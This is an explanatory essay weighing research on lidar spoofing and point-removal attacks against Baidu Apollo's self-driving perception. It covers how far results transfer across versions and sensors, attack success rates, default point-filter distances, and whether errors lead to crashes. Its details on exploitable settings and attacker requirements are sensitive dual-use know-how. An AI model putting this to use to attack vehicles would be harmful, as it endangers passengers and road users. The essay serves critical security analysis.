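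### What partnerships and rankings can show

The evidence that companies use Apollo is weaker than the evidence about shared designs. The partnerships and production agreements that Cao and colleagues cited in 2019 show that manufacturers took the platform seriously, but not which perception network, if any, went into a particular vehicle.

In 2021 the MSF-ADV team wrote that Apollo ranked among the top four developers of self-driving systems, citing an April 2020 Navigant Research announcement whose headline lists Baidu, Waymo, Ford and Cruise. A ranking of companies is weak evidence of how closely Baidu's public code matches the software in its own cars. The team also noted that Apollo had been providing taxi rides in China for months, but this is weak evidence too, because "Apollo" is the name of both the public code and Baidu's wider driving business.

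The removal team described Apollo and systems built on ROS (a common set of robotics software) as a de facto standard at companies including BMW and Bosch. It cited *How to Start with Self-Driving Cars Using ROS*, an introductory web article, which is weak evidence of what carmakers put into production.

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was already operating on public roads when Sun and colleagues published in 2020. None of the Michigan studies identifies the software release or the lidars on those taxis, so they don't show how closely the taxis resembled the public version of Apollo. According to Apollo's disclaimer, commercial deployments add security defences.

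Systems that share a design can also differ in risk, so knowing only that a company uses PointPillars is not enough to predict how well a defence will work. In the Irvine and Keio tests, timing randomisation protected Apollo's version of PointPillars well in most cases but did not protect the version trained on nuScenes.

White-box attacks also require knowledge of the target car's perception software. The MSF-ADV team argued that an attacker could buy or rent a self-driving car and reverse-engineer this software, as other researchers had done with Tesla's Autopilot. This is plausible for a car on sale to the public but harder for a robotaxi, which passengers don't own. For cars an attacker cannot obtain, Cao and colleagues suggest on their project page designing an object for a known network and hoping that it also works on the unknown one. They acknowledge that, without access to other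 companies' software, it is unclear whether those companies' cars are vulnerable.

### A target that keeps changing

Apollo's release numbers don't reliably indicate how much its perception has changed. Versions 5.0 and 5.5 use the same lidar and camera networks, according to Cao and colleagues, so the 2020 study and the main MSF-ADV tests attacked the same lidar network even though the version numbers differed. Between versions 2.5 and 5.5, however, the lidar network's layers increased by 43.9% and its trainable parameters by 65.0%.

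The larger network was not consistently safer. In the MSF-ADV tests with a toy car, replacing the 2.5 lidar network with the 5.5 one made the attack slightly less successful:

| Camera network | With the 2.5 lidar network | With the 5.5 lidar network |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | 96% | 91% |
| YOLO v3 | 97% | 93% |

These differences are only four or five scenes in 100, so they could be partly due to chance. Blind laser traces that had failed on Apollo in 2019 often fooled the 5.0 network in 2020. The same update may have helped a little against reshaped objects but made simple spoofing easier, though the two spoofing studies used different equipment and scans.

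Baidu later made a larger change by moving to PointPillars, so success rates measured on the older network no longer apply to the current one. The move was not a security fix, since the 2020 attack had also fooled PointPillars.

When the removal team presented its attack in August 2023, Apollo 5.0 was well out of date. The Irvine and Keio group was already using version 7.0 for its driving simulations that year. None of the attack studies described here tested the later version 10.0.

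An attack's effect depends on Apollo's settings as well as its networks. The removal team listed the distance below which Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 discard points by default: 90 cm for the VLP-16 and the HDL-64E, 40 cm for the VLP-32c, 30 cm for a sensor from LSLidar and zero for several from Robosense. With a Robosense lidar, the region where false points vanish therefore depends on the sensor and its driver rather than on Apollo's filter. Two cars running the same release could respond differently to the same attack, and a company can change the defaults.

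### A 16-beam attack on a 64-beam scan

Most of the Apollo results take what the laser could do to a 16-beam VLP-16 and apply it to scans from a 64-beam lidar. The mismatch is easiest to see in the removal attack. In the team's indoor tests, clearing 45° meant removing about 3,600 points from the VLP-16. For the driving simulation, the team set up a lidar with 64 beams and a horizontal spacing of 0.1°:

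64 × (1 / 0.1) = 640 points per degree

The simulated attack angle of 5° covers up to 3,200 points, close to the most the equipment had reliably removed indoors. An angle of 10° covers up to 6,400, well above that limit. Although the simulated angles are much smaller than 45°, on a 64-beam sensor they may require about as much from the laser, or more.

This comparison has limits. On some sensors, one laser pulse can reach more than one receiver at a time, so an attacker would need fewer pulses. Attack equipment also improves, so an estimate of what a laser can do becomes outdated as quickly as a detector does. In 2020, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception* called it impractical "in the near future" to inject many points. Within three years, two groups were spoofing thousands of points.

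The sensors have changed too. In UC Irvine's account of the work, Takami Sato said that injecting a chosen pattern "works only on first-generation LiDAR systems". For a car with newer lidars, the Michigan results on fake vehicles are mainly evidence that the detector would accept the fake points if an attacker could inject them.

The group could have avoided some of the mismatch. When the removal team recorded a pedestrian with a VLP-16, it ran Autoware on the scans, describing it as the only public model for that sensor. Two years earlier, the MSF-ADV team had used VLP-16 versions of Apollo's 2.5 and 5.5 networks on its miniature road. Yulong Cao worked on both studies. If those versions still ran, the removal team could have tested Apollo directly on unedited recordings of the laser attack instead of on edited data.

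### From a detection error to a crash

An attack success rate counts errors in single scans, but a car uses a tracker and a planner to act on many scans, so the rate can differ greatly from how often an attack changes the car's driving. In Fudan University's simulations, the 2020 attack fooled Apollo's detector about half the time, but the car braked sharply in only two of 15 drives. With so few drives, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, which is still below the rate at which the attack fooled the detector.

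Removal attacks show a similar gap. Apollo had no collisions in the simulated runs with the XT32, probably because its tracker kept following objects when detection briefly failed. But it hit MSF-ADV's cone, which both networks missed in every frame.

The early studies did little to measure the stages after perception. Cao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they had not comprehensively analysed the software beyond perception, and that they had not designed their objective to target any particular driving decision. Their simulations used only scans in which the attack had already worked.

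Some later descriptions left out that caution. The 2020 project page says that lidar spoofing is practical in the real world and cites Adv-LiDAR as a demonstration, although the Adv-LiDAR paper had said its results could not show this directly.

The MSF-ADV team defended its use of simulation by noting that companies such as Waymo also rely on it heavily. This is a fair point about the method, but Waymo can compare its simulations with the cars it operates, and the researchers had no such check against Baidu's fleet.

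A car may also have a separate emergency braking system. Cao and colleagues cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems failed 60% of the time on popular models, including the Toyota Camry and the Tesla Model 3. If a backup failed that often, it would reduce collisions by 40%, which is substantial, but many would still happen. The figure comes from driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, so it is a poor guide to how well a robotaxi's backup would work. Even a successful emergency stop could be dangerous, because another car could hit the vehicle from behind.

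Adv-LiDAR does harm by making the car stop for a fake obstacle, so emergency braking is no defence against it, and a cautious planner may make it more effective. The same caution helps against attacks that hide real obstacles, since Apollo normally stops more than 10 m short of an obstacle and such an attack has to begin before the car has slowed down. A company that changes how cautious its planner is could therefore make its cars safer against one attack but more exposed to the other.

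### Baidu's part in the research

Baidu knew about some of this work because its research division took part in both studies of printed objects. Synced (2019) described the first as a test on Baidu's "home-grown" platform. The division's participation shows that people at Baidu considered the problem worth studying, but not whether the team responsible for Baidu's cars changed anything as a result.

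The researchers' accounts of their formal disclosures include no public statement from Baidu accepting or disputing the findings, and no fix that the researchers could test. Some of the companies that replied to the MSF-ADV team also met with it, but the project page does not name them. The removal team's paper does not report a reply from the developers the team notified.

### Attacks outside experiments

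The researchers did the lidar spoofing in these studies themselves, on sensors and vehicles they controlled. They did not survey road incidents, so their results cannot establish whether anyone has spoofed the lidar on a car in service or how often that might happen.

Such an incident could be hard to recognise. The laser light is invisible, and from the outside a car that stopped for false points would look like one that had made an ordinary mistake. Investigators would need the raw lidar data, and preferably the camera images from the same moment. An empty wedge in the scan would suggest the Physical Removal Attack, while a large patch of randomly scattered points would suggest high-frequency removal. A small car-shaped cluster would be more ambiguous, because detectors sometimes report nonexistent vehicles even without an attack.
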